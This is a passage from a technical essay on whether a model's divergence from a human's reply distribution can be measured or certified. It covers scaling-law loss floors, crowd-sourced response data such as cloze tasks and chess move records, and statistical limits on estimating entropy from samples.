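The first fit went wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step until further steps barely reduce the error. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best fit. This also made their confidence intervals too narrow. They computed the intervals by repeating the fit on resampled runs, but each repeat stopped close to where it had started, so the results hardly varied. For one quantity calculated from α and β, they reported an interval of 0.454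 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded β to 0.28 in the published paper, which made the formula fit visibly worse.

The choice of fit changes how far a network appears to be from people. Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula puts Chinchilla's loss 0.227 nats per token above the floor, or 114 nats per reply. The corrected formula gives 0.157 nats per token, or 78 nats per reply.

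The corrected floor also depends on how the parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three possible sets of counts for these networks, which differ by up to 15.2%. Switching between them made no significant difference to E. The researchers then added the same constant to every count, which roughly imitates including or leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, E rose from 1.565 to 1.897. The extremes are unrealistic, since the smallest network has only 42 million parameters, but about 16 million of those do represent the vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues call the rise in E gentle, which is accurate for their purpose of choosing how large a network to train.

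### A different formula, a different floor

Measured losses contain some evidence of a floor. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line, and adding a floor curves it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. But other formulas can produce a similar curve without levelling off at the same value.

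Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 networks with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code. They fitted two formulas to the results. The standard formula gave a floor of 0.2193. The other, Farseer, in which the benefit of extra data depends on network size, gave a floor of 0.0000008.

Both formulas matched the 117 runs closely, with average errors of 1.03% for the standard one and 0.82% for Farseer. On three larger runs that neither fit had used, Farseer's errors were between 0.1% and 1.0%, against 1.7% to 3.5% for the standard formula. The best of these three networks had a loss of 0.254. Under the standard formula, 14% of that loss is divergence and the rest is entropy, but under Farseer practically all of it is divergence.

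A large enough experiment could rule out the higher floor but couldn't confirm either floor. Farseer's constants imply that a network with 29 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of code, would have a loss of about 0.20.

Luo and colleagues argue that a floor near zero makes sense. In any finite collection of code, a particular run of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice, so only one token follows it and the entropy of the next token is zero. But the programmers might have continued the same code in many ways, and the collection records only one of them, so its zero entropy isn't evidence about the programmers. A network that had learned only which token followed each context in its training data would do badly on new code.

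### The choice of runs

The estimates also depend on which networks the researchers train. Many studies use the same number of tokens per parameter for every network. If D is always 20N, both shrinking terms in the formula are powers of N, and because α and β are usually close, the terms shrink at nearly the same rate as N grows. Very different values of A and B then fit equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that this instability grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The estimate of E is less affected, because a simpler formula with a single shrinking term can still fit such runs. Kricheli and colleagues also checked 24 published designs. Thirteen varied the ratio of tokens to parameters too little to pass their test, but Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed.

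They also trained about 1,900 small networks to compare two designs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other combined 10 network sizes with 12 amounts of data. Fits to results from the second design predicted the losses of other networks better in 97.3% of comparisons.

The design that predicted better could still give an implausible floor. In one fit to Wikipedia text, it gave an E of zero, the lowest value the program allowed, which would mean that Wikipedia's writers are perfectly predictable. Memorisation may have lowered the losses, which came from the networks' third pass through their training text. The two designs also gave different exponents for how fast the ideal network size grows with computing power, 0.36 and 0.68. Kricheli and colleagues conclude that an answer based on the first design's constants reflects the design and not the data.

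### A floor for the web pages of August 2026

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor for their August 2026 web pages by assuming that it is the same for every network. They used 28 groups of similar networks from five families. For each group they measured the average loss and the part of it that combining the networks removes, then fitted

average loss = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ

Combining the networks removes the last term, and the middle term is the error they share. The researchers worked out c and γ for each family from the disagreements between its networks. That left 11 constants (one E, plus an A and an α for each family) to estimate from 28 average losses.

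To see how firmly the losses determine E, they tried many values of E and refitted A and α for each. They kept every value whose squared error was at most 1.26 times the smallest, a nominal 95% criterion. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte, and values from 0.260 to 0.352 met the criterion. They then lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the same pages.

That correction is a reason for caution about the method, because the curves alone allowed a floor of 0.352 even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K2-Base already had losses below that. The researchers' earlier extrapolation put the floor for C4, the 2019 web text, at 0.437 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of 0.417 on that text and DeepSeek-V3-Base has 0.430. Those two networks may have memorised some of C4, so the extrapolation isn't necessarily wrong. If it is too high, the error is dangerous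 because it makes a network look closer to people than it is.

The top of the final range is a measured loss, but the bottom depends entirely on the formula. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the range a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval, because it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of documents, the random seeds, and the fits for c and γ, as well as any systematic error.

They name the unknown floor as their most important limitation. They estimate how much of a network's divergence from people shows up as disagreement between similar networks, and this estimate depends on E. For Qwen networks with a trillion parameters, they project a share of 33% at the central estimate of the floor and 17% to 42% across the range. Their main conclusion, that the share grows with network size, is less sensitive to the floor. For the public families, it would reverse only if the floor were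 below 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family.

The researchers needed a separate floor for their character-level networks, which can look back at most 512 bytes and were mostly tested on FineWeb-Edu instead of the August pages. They extrapolated again from public networks under the same limits and got 0.411 nats per byte. The upper end of the range is Kimi-K2-Base's loss under those limits, 0.442. The new central value is 0.094 nats per byte higher than the one for the August pages, or about 210 nats over a 2,250-byte reply.

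### The uncertainty over one reply

The range for the August pages is about 165 nats per reply, which is 16,500 times the 0.01 nats allowed. The table compares this range with the other changes in E, at 500 tokens or 2,250 bytes per reply.

| Source of the difference | Change in E | Nats per reply | Multiple of epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error in Epoch AI's fit | 0.03 per token | 15 | 1,500 |
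| Correcting Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | 0.124 per token | 62 | 6,200 |
| Range for the August 2026 pages | 0.0735 per byte | 165 | 16,500 |
| Changing every parameter count by up to 40 million either way | 0.332 per token | 166 | 16,600 |

If the floor is in the range for the August pages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is between 0 and 165 nats per reply from the people who wrote them, with a central value of 37. The lower end is zero because the range is cut off at the network's own loss, so it isn't evidence that the network might be perfect.

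If the error shrank with the square root of the number of networks, narrowing the range to 0.01 nats per reply would take about 270 million times as many networks. The formula could still be wrong, because extra networks would reduce only random error.

### A floor for one family and one context length

Even a perfect extrapolation gives only the lowest loss that one kind of network can reach, which may be higher than the entropy. For example, the loss of networks that never read the incoming letters would level off above the entropy, however large the networks became. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for networks that handle both images and text, explicitly states the required assumption that both designs can eliminate every error that depends on their architecture as they grow.

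Limited training data can have the same effect. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level networks of different sizes on the same 8.5 billion bytes, the fitted curve levelled off at 0.657 nats per byte, because the loss still included the term for limited data. Extrapolating from network size alone would have put the floor about 550 nats per reply above their own estimate for that text.

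The floor also depends on how much context the networks can use. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides it into a part that extra context would remove and a part that would remain. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the removable part shrinks as context grows. The researchers assume that the entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its final value as n^−γ. From the losses of trained networks, they estimate a γ of 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At that rate, the context must be about 14 times as long to halve the removable part. The estimate comes from short contexts and from losses, which only bound the entropy from above.

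Their theory also explains why loss might follow a power law in the amount of data. With more text, a network can detect weaker links between distant tokens, and so use a longer context. The theory predicted the exponents for small networks well from the statistics of the text alone. But the final entropy is an unknown constant in the theory, so even a correct exponent wouldn't reveal the floor.

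A floor for web pages also doesn't measure the entropy of the person whose letters the network answers. If an evaluator instead measured public networks of many sizes on that person's replies and extrapolated the results, the floor would be the person's entropy plus the KL divergence from the person's distribution of replies to the crowd's. This is because public networks learned from millions of writers, so as they grow they approach the best prediction of what someone in that crowd might write in answer to the letter.

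## Asking many people to respond to the same input

Real text almost never repeats a context, but an experimenter can repeat one by showing the same sentence or image to many people and recording each person's answer. The share of people who give an answer is an estimate of its probability. From these shares, the experimenter can calculate the entropy and the forward KL in that context without assuming anything about how loss falls as networks grow.

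### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs and the people. The results describe only the population that answered.
2. Show each input to many people, who answer without seeing each other's responses.
3. Mix in some questions with obvious answers, and exclude people who often get them wrong.
4. Decide which answers count as the same. Researchers usually ignore capital letters and may also merge singulars with plurals. Merging can only lower the measured KL, so too much of it hides real differences.
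5. Divide the count for each answer by the total, and compare these shares with the network's probabilities.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second group of people in place of the network.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, followed most of these steps to build CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgements about 10,000 photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a deer or a truck. The images are only 32 pixels wide, which helps because people rarely disagree about sharp images. The researchers paid 2,571 people $1.50 each to sort 200 images apiece, and excluded 14 who failed the attention checks. That left 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image, for roughly $3,900.

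Networks trained on one correct label per image didn't match how people's answers were split across labels, even when the network's top answer was right. Training on the share of people who chose each label brought the networks' predictions closer to people's answers. It also lowered their loss on the ordinary labels of other images from about 0.7 to 0.5.

### Small samples make people look predictable

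Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, even with 51 responses per image and ten possible answers. If someone tosses a fair coin once, the only result has a share of 100%, so the estimated entropy is zero instead of 0.693 nats. With two tosses, the results agree half the time, and the estimate averages 0.347 nats.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a proof that this *plug-in* estimate, which treats the observed shares as the true probabilities, is never too high on average. With K possible answers and n responses, it is too low by about

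(K − 1) / 2n nats

The forward KL equals the network's loss on the answers minus their entropy, so it has the opposite error. A perfect imitator would therefore seem to be about (K − 1)/(2n) nats from people.

With 20 possible answers and 40 responses, the error is about 0.24 nats, about 12,000 times the letter-answering network's allowance of 0.00002 nats per token. Reducing the error to that allowance would take about 475,000 responses to the same context, or more than 1,300 hours of answering at ten seconds each. Averaging over many contexts doesn't cancel the error, because it has the same sign in all of them.

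The simplest remedy adds the missing amount back. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) describes the Miller–Madow correction, which uses the formula above but replaces K, which is usually unknown, with the number of different answers that people gave. If 20 answers are possible but the 40 people gave only 12 of them, the correction adds 0.14 nats and leaves an error of about 0.10. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) lists several more elaborate corrections, including one that estimates how much of the total probability the observed answers cover. For an open question such as "What is the next word?", any such method relies on a guess about words that no participant used.

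An entropy estimate can also seem stable before it has converged. In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) examined how many people must complete a sentence before the estimated entropy of its last word stops changing. They called an estimate stable once it changed by less than 0.005 bits per additional response. 90% of sentences met this standard within 81 responses in English and 111 in German. But if the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, an estimate that is still rising by 0.005 bits per response after 81 responses has about 0.4 bits, or 0.28 nats, left to rise. An error of this size may be acceptable when choosing sentences for a psychology experiment, but it is 14,000 times the allowance per token.

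### Is disagreement noise or signal?

Many projects that collect human judgements treat disagreement as a fault, and either take a majority vote or discard the items on which people disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this wastes information, because several answers are often reasonable. Plank calls such differences *human label variation* and uses "error" only for mistakes such as lapses of attention.

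The majority answer is the wrong target for an imitator. If 60% of people say "yes" and 40% say "no", a network that always outputs "yes" matches the majority but has an infinite forward KL.

Disagreement that persists among carefully screened participants is less likely to be noise. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 answers to each of 4,645 questions, mostly about whether a statement follows from a short text. About 40% of applicants for the main task failed the entry test, and the researchers later blocked anyone who scored below 75% on hidden questions with near-unanimous answers. Many questions still divided people. For example, one text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither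 correct nor incorrect".

Some disagreement between annotators is still error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to label 500 of these items and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations anonymously, including their own, and failed to approve 11% of their own. The study counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it approved their own explanation for it, which made 129 of the 878 labels errors. Without these errors, the items still averaged 1.5 valid labels each. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same records to separate disagreement caused by an item's difficulty from disagreement caused by lasting differences between annotators.

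Whether to remove errors depends on what the imitator is supposed to copy. If a theorem compares it with a trusted person's actual behaviour, that behaviour includes the person's slips. Suppose 1% of someone's answers are slips that they would never give on purpose, and an evaluator deletes them. A perfect copy of the person, slips included, is −ln 0.99 or about 0.01 nats from the cleaned record, which uses up the allowance for a whole reply. A network that matches the cleaned record perfectly has an infinite forward KL from the real person.

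### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect imitator wouldn't match a sample of people exactly, so researchers need to know what score it would get. They usually estimate this with the *noise ceiling*, the agreement between two groups of people who respond to the same inputs. Nie and colleagues recruited a separate group to give another 100 answers per item for 200 items from each of their three collections. The table shows the average forward KL from the first group of people, in nats.

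| Collection | Equal probability for every answer | Best of nine networks | Second group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (three answers) | 0.546 | 0.468 | 0.041 |
| MNLI (three answers) | 0.356 | 0.665 | 0.038 |
| αNLI (two answers) | 0.406 | 0.827 | 0.037 |

On two of the three collections, every network did worse than a baseline that gives every answer equal probability. The networks date from 2020 or earlier and were trained to pick a single correct label, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The SNLI and MNLI items were also unusually hard, because the researchers had selected ones on which the original annotators disagreed.

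The last column matters more for an imitation guarantee. With three possible answers, chance alone would put two groups of 100 people from the same population about 0.02 nats apart. The rest of the measured 0.04 nats may come from real differences between the groups or from rare answers, for which the approximation is poor. Either way, the second group is about 0.04 nats from the first on a single multiple-choice question, which is four times the allowance for an entire 500-token reply.

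With fewer answers per item, sampling noise can hide almost all of an imitator's error. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which fifteen teams predicted disagreement about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. For irony, a yes-or-no judgement with about five annotators per item, the organisers measured the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The best team averaged 0.42, against 0.52 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every item. But if the population is evenly divided on an item, a perfect prediction of 50% would still average 0.375 against five responses, so a score of 0.42 on such items would be close to the best possible.

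Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped it because research had found it counterintuitive as a measure of distance. A good result on their new scores doesn't guarantee that KL is small. A network that gives no probability to an answer chosen by 1% of people can be only 0.02 from the human distribution in Manhattan distance, although its forward KL is infinite.

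### Guessing the next word

The closest match to a language model's task is the *cloze* task, in which people read the start of a text and supply the next word. *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading* describes the Provo corpus, a well-known collection of such answers. It contains 55 short passages of news, popular science and fiction. Each of 470 people guessed every word of five passages in turn, which gives about 40 guesses per word. All the participants were native speakers of American English, according to *Prediction as a basis for skilled reading*.

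*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared several networks with these guesses. Because networks produce tokens and people gave whole words, the researchers generated text from each network and kept the first complete word. To find the noise ceiling, they split the people who had answered each context into two groups and measured the total variation distance between them, which averaged 0.42. The distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The ChatGPT of the time was furthest from people, at 0.76 when asked 40 separate times and 0.82 when asked for a list of 40 words.

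To make these differences easier to interpret, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60% of them before the scores were similar to human scores. GPT-2 appeared better calibrated than people on a common calibration score, but that score is based on how often the top prediction is correct, so it leaves out most of the distribution.

In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) asked whether networks do badly because their training rarely shows them more than one continuation of a context. They trained two small models further on most of the Provo passages and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average total variation distance from people.

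| Extra training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word that really came next in the passage | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Second group of people, for comparison | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, improved most, but it then did worse on factual questions with only one right answer.

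Much of the human distance of 0.443 is probably due to chance, so a network's distance of 0.499 doesn't show that it is close to people. If 20 words were equally likely, two groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by about 0.51 on average. A perfect imitator sampled 40 times would differ from 40 people by only about 0.38, because larger samples are less noisy. It would therefore beat the human ceiling, and a network that only matched the ceiling could still be far from people. The allowance of 0.00002 nats per token corresponds to a total variation distance of at most about 0.003, less than a hundredth of the chance difference in this example.

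Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared relatively small Pythia models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with people's answers to 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 responses. Larger models generally fit the answers better, but the best correlation was only about 0.49. The best model gave only about 25% probability to words that three quarters of people chose. The researchers used the probability of each word's first token, which is never lower than that of the whole word, so the real shortfall may be larger. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.452, on the same sentences. It also found less agreement on unlikely words, perhaps partly because so few people gave them.

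Some of the gap may come from the task. In an example from *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), people had to finish the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with one word. People's top answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". One Pythia model's top five included "new", which can't end the sentence but could naturally come next in ordinary text. A network that imitated writers perfectly would also give some probability to "new", and would score worse on this test as a result.

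Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues compared only the entropies of the responses, and found that GPT-4o's were closest to people's. They still concluded that language models can't replace human responses. Matching entropies would be weak evidence of imitation, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which words they belong to. If 82% of people end "She likes her tea with milk and" with "sugar", 12% with "honey" and 6% with "stevia", a network that gives the same three probabilities to "salt", "pepper" and "mustard" has the same entropy as people.

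Cloze data also can't be used to check small probabilities. With 100 responses, a word that one person in 1,000 would choose usually doesn't appear, so it can't be distinguished from a word that one in a million would choose. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) found that language models predict people's reading times better than cloze answers do, partly because the models make such fine distinctions. Reading times are indirect evidence, since they measure how hard a word is to process rather than how often people would write it.

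### Chess openings

Chess offers far more human decisions per context. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that predict the move a player of a given strength will make, which is often not the best move. Maia predicted the player's actual move 46% to 52% of the time. A later version, described in *Maia-2* (2024), was trained on 169 million games from the website Lichess.

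Standard games all start from the same position, in which White has 20 possible moves. A collection of 169 million games therefore contains 169 million responses to that position, and the small-sample error is about 0.00000006 nats, far below the 0.00002 required. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions. If they were equally common, each would occur more than 400,000 times. The number of possible sequences grows about twentyfold or more with every further move, and by the middle of the game most positions are new.

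An evaluator could therefore check a network's probabilities for the first few moves almost exactly. Chess researchers have mostly reported a simpler measure, the share of moves that the network predicts correctly. It is the main automatic measure in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). This measure can't show that a network's probabilities are close to people's. If players choose one move 52% of the time and another 48%, a perfect imitator's top prediction is right 52% of the time. A network that gives the first move a probability of 100% is also right 52% of the time, although its forward KL is infinite.

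Counting how often people played each move in a common opening shows the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach there. In a position that occurred only once, both that maximum and the entropy are unknown, so nobody can tell how far an accuracy of 52% falls short of perfect imitation.

A good result on openings might not carry over to the rest of the game, because positions that recur thousands of times in a test also recur thousands of times in training, which gives a network its best chance to learn how humans play them. Unfamiliar positions are more worrying for a safety guarantee.

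### From a crowd's answers to one person's actions

Most of these datasets combine answers from many people. Jacobs and colleagues point out that cloze probabilities rest on the strong assumption that everyone chooses words by the same random process. This assumption fails if people have fixed favourites, like the two colleagues, one of whom always answered "yes" and the other "no".

Learning a person's individual habits improves predictions of their responses. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained Maia further on individual players' games. With 40,000 games per player, the resulting models reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the Maia closest to the player's strength. In the competition on disagreement, the three best systems predicted each annotator separately and then combined the predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues report that examples of an annotator's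 earlier answers helped the winning system a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference.

A pool of people is the right target if the network replaces a team in which a randomly chosen member answers each letter. If the theorem concerns one trusted person, that person has to supply all the answers. Someone who has played 40,000 games of chess has made White's first move about 20,000 times, and an estimate from those moves would still have an error of about 0.0005 nats, or 24 times the allowance per token. The player's habits may also have changed over those games. Collecting 475,000 guesses at one word from one person would take about 33 weeks of full-time work, and the person would soon get bored or start to remember their earlier answers.

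Answering a researcher's question also differs from doing the job. A participant in a cloze task guesses how a stranger's sentence continues, while the writer knew what they wanted to say. People who sort images or judge statements for pay face no consequences beyond the study. Someone asked how they would reply to an angry customer might describe a more patient reply than they would send. A network could match people's answers in such studies and still differ from what they do at work.

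The method does not work for whole replies. If 1,000 people answer the same letter, they will probably write 1,000 different replies. Each reply then has a share of 1/1,000, and the plug-in entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whether the true entropy is 100 nats or 1,200. Giulianelli and colleagues had up to 92 human stories for the same prompt, but they call the human distribution over texts implicit or even hypothetical, and they compared only properties such as shared words and similarity of meaning.

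An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by using the chain rule, stopping at random points in human replies and asking only for the next word. But each point is a separate context that again needs hundreds of thousands of answers. In the person's actual work, each letter arrives once and gets one reply, and an evaluator can't show from one reply per letter that the divergence is small without further assumptions.

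## Why single samples cannot certify a small divergence

To show that a network's forward KL is at most 0.01 nats per reply, an evaluator must show that the person's entropy is at most 0.01 nats below the network's loss. Any limit on what the evaluator can prove about entropy from samples therefore also limits what they can prove about how close the network is to the person.

The loss is not the obstacle. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a margin of error for it that holds for any person whatever, provided that the loss on one reply can't exceed some maximum F:

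margin = F × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Here N is the number of replies and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Such a maximum exists if the network gives every token at least some fixed minimum probability. If that minimum is one in five million, F is about 7,700 nats for a 500-token reply, and a million replies give a margin of about 10 nats at 95% confidence. That is far from 0.01, but the margin keeps shrinking as N grows. Lower bounds on entropy behave very differently.

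### At most 2 ln N + 5 nats

Suppose a method uses N independent replies to compute a lower bound on the person's entropy, and the bound is correct 99% of the time whatever the person's distribution (a *distribution-free* guarantee). A theorem by McAllester and Stratos implies that, with 50 or more replies, the bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. The last column below converts this limit to tokens, at 2.56 nats each.

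| Number of replies | Highest lower bound on entropy (nats) | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 7 |
| 1 million | 32.6 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 60.3 | 24 |

A trillion replies could therefore certify the entropy of about two dozen tokens. Certifying 1,280 nats, the loss on a whole reply, would take about 10^277 replies.

The proof alters the person's distribution in a way that the sample almost never reveals. It leaves the kN² most likely replies as they are, where k is a number such as 34, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² replies. In N draws from either distribution, the rarer replies almost never repeat, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. But the altered distribution has only 2kN² possible replies, so its entropy is at most ln 2kN². A method that is reliable for the altered distribution can't give a higher number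 there, so it will almost never give one for the original distribution either, because the samples look the same.

The plug-in estimate is a rough lower bound because it is never too high on average. When all N replies are different, it equals ln N, which is about half of this limit, so a better method could at most roughly double it.

A lower bound on entropy is a claim about every possible predictor, including ones nobody has built. McAllester and Stratos describe such bounds as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", because a bound would show that nothing could predict the person better. They are not surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

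For reverse KL, even proving that a network is far from a person is difficult. Suppose an evaluator knows the network's probabilities exactly and has N human replies. McAllester and Stratos show that no distribution-free lower bound on the reverse KL can reliably exceed ln N, or 13.8 nats for a million replies. This is because the person might behave exactly like the network in one reply out of N, which would keep the reverse KL below ln N, yet a sample of N replies would have at least a one-in-four chance of including no such reply. Forward KL has no such limit, so comparing the network with a better one can prove a large gap.

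### A population with a hidden list

The entropy theorem covers methods that use only how often replies repeat. An evaluator can also read the replies and look up the network's probability for each one, but a similar construction shows that this extra information doesn't help.

Take a single letter, and let the evaluator collect as many human replies to it as they like. Now imagine that the human population came about as follows:

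1. Someone drew 10^20 replies to the letter from the network and wrote them in a list.
2. Everyone who answers the letter picks an entry from the list at random.
3. The evaluator, who doesn't know about the list, collects a billion of these answers.

Every human reply originally came from the network, so a sample of a billion looks exactly like a billion of the network's own replies unless two people pick the same entry from the list. The chance of that is about N²/2M, or 0.5%, where N is the number of replies and M is the length of the list. The network's loss on the human replies matches the average surprise of its own replies, so the calibration check passes. A MAUVE score or a human judge wouldn't reveal a difference either.

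The population's entropy is at most ln 10^20, or 46 nats. If the network's loss is 1,280 nats per reply, the forward KL is at least 1,280 − 46 = 1,234 nats, more than 120,000 times epsilon. The reverse KL is infinite, because the network can produce replies that aren't on the list. If the people had chosen their words with exactly the network's probabilities, both divergences would be zero, but the evaluator would have seen the same kind of sample. Any method that certified the network in that case would therefore almost always certify it for the population with the list too.

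A less contrived population has the same property. Suppose that for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive, mood, memories and habits already determine how they would answer the letter today. Then a randomly chosen person's answer has an entropy of at most ln 8,000,000,000, or 22.8 nats, however varied the answers look. Whether this is the right population to compare the network with is a matter of definition that no sample can settle.

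A gap of 1,234 nats could also be harmless. A random list of 10^20 replies contains almost the same share of rude or disastrous ones as the network's output does, unless that share is extremely small. Most of the KL comes from which of the countless acceptable wordings happen to be on the list. An evaluator who cares only about the rate of one recognisable harm can count cases of it and ignore the list. But a safety theorem that requires a KL below epsilon still does not apply to this population.

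### When no letter arrives twice

In real work, an evaluator has many letters with one reply each, and the guaranteed entropy then falls to zero.

Suppose a clerk approves half of all payment requests, and no two requests are alike. The clerk might be tossing a coin, or applying a fixed rule that nobody has worked out, under which approvals look random. The record of requests and decisions looks the same in both cases. A network that approves each request with probability 50% imitates the coin-tosser perfectly but is 0.693 nats per decision from the rule-follower. If the rule-follower approves exactly the legitimate requests, this difference matters a great deal, because the network would approve half of the fraudulent ones.

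Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that more data doesn't help if contexts never recur. The task is to give an interval for the probability of a "yes" in a new context that contains the true probability 95% of the time, averaged over contexts, whatever the distribution. Any such interval must also contain the actual answer, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. For the coin-tossing clerk, the intervals must have an average length of at least 0.95, however many decisions are on record. Someone who ignored the record could do equally well by giving the whole range from 0 to 1 nineteen times out of twenty and an empty interval the other time.

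This proof also uses a hidden list of M contexts, each with its own fixed answer, and all requests come from that list. The chance that n requests include a repeat is at most about n²/M, so choosing a large enough M makes a repeat as unlikely as required.

The same construction works for whole replies. Suppose someone draws one reply from the network for every possible letter, and the person always gives that reply. The person's entropy given the letter is zero, so the entire loss of 1,280 nats is divergence. If no letter arrives twice, this can't be detected from any number of letters, so a distribution-free method can't reliably give a lower bound above zero on the person's entropy.

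Repeated contexts change the result. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study cases between a handful of contexts and infinitely many. They count the fewest contexts that together cover most of the cases, and call this number the *effective support size*. Useful intervals are possible only if it is well below n², where n is the sample size. Under good conditions, the length of the intervals then shrinks in proportion to

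M^(1/4) / n^(1/2)

with M now standing for the effective support size. Knowing exactly how common each context is doesn't improve the limit, because the uncertainty is about the answers.

Useful intervals are possible even when M is larger than n and most new contexts never appeared in the sample, because the contexts that happened to repeat are a random selection and show how accurate the predictions are on average. But if incoming letters are about as varied as the replies appear to be, there are around e^1280, or 10^556, possible letters, and the evaluator would need a sample of roughly 10^278.

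Two answers to the same request show whether the clerk is consistent. Suppose we score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, subtract the network's probability from each answer, and multiply the results. If the answers are independent, the average product equals the squared difference between the network's probability and the clerk's. Lee and Barber's method uses a more general version of this calculation. With the 50% network, the coin-tosser's products are 0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so they average zero. The rule-follower gives the same answer both times, so the product is always 0.25. Two answers to each of twenty requests would almost certainly be enough to tell the clerks apart, provided that the clerk doesn't remember the earlier answers.

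Collecting two replies to each letter helps much less when the replies are long. Suppose each letter has its own hidden list of 100 million possible replies. If a million letters each get two replies, there is only about a 1% chance that any letter gets the same reply twice, even though the entropy of the replies to each letter is at most 18.4 nats.

### Estimators for a limited number of outcomes

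We can get better results if we assume that there are at most k possible outcomes. Valiant and Valiant (2011) show in *Estimating the Unseen* how to estimate entropy to within a small constant from about k/log k samples, even though many outcomes may never appear in them.

Valiant and Valiant's method starts from the number of outcomes that appeared once, twice, three times and so on. They trace the idea to the naturalist Corbet, who caught butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. Corbet found 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Valiant and Valiant's algorithm looks for a distribution that would probably produce similar counts, then calculates its entropy. They also prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples, because some distributions with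 different entropies produce almost the same counts. If a sample of replies contains no repeats, its counts fit every distribution with enough possible replies.

Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, work out how the required sample grows with precision. Up to a constant factor, an error of at most ε nats requires whichever of these is larger:

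k / (ε ln k)  or  (ln k)² / ε²

The expression on the left is the sample size needed to remove systematic error, and the one on the right is the sample size needed to average out random error. For a single token, with k = 50,000 and ε set to the allowance of 0.00002 nats, the formula gives about 230 million answers for the systematic error and 290 billion for the random error, all in one context. Averaging over many contexts would reduce only the random error.

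For whole replies, k is 50,000^500, or about 10^2,349, and the required sample is over 10^2,300 replies. Even if the person chose among only 10^556 replies, the required sample would be over 10^550.

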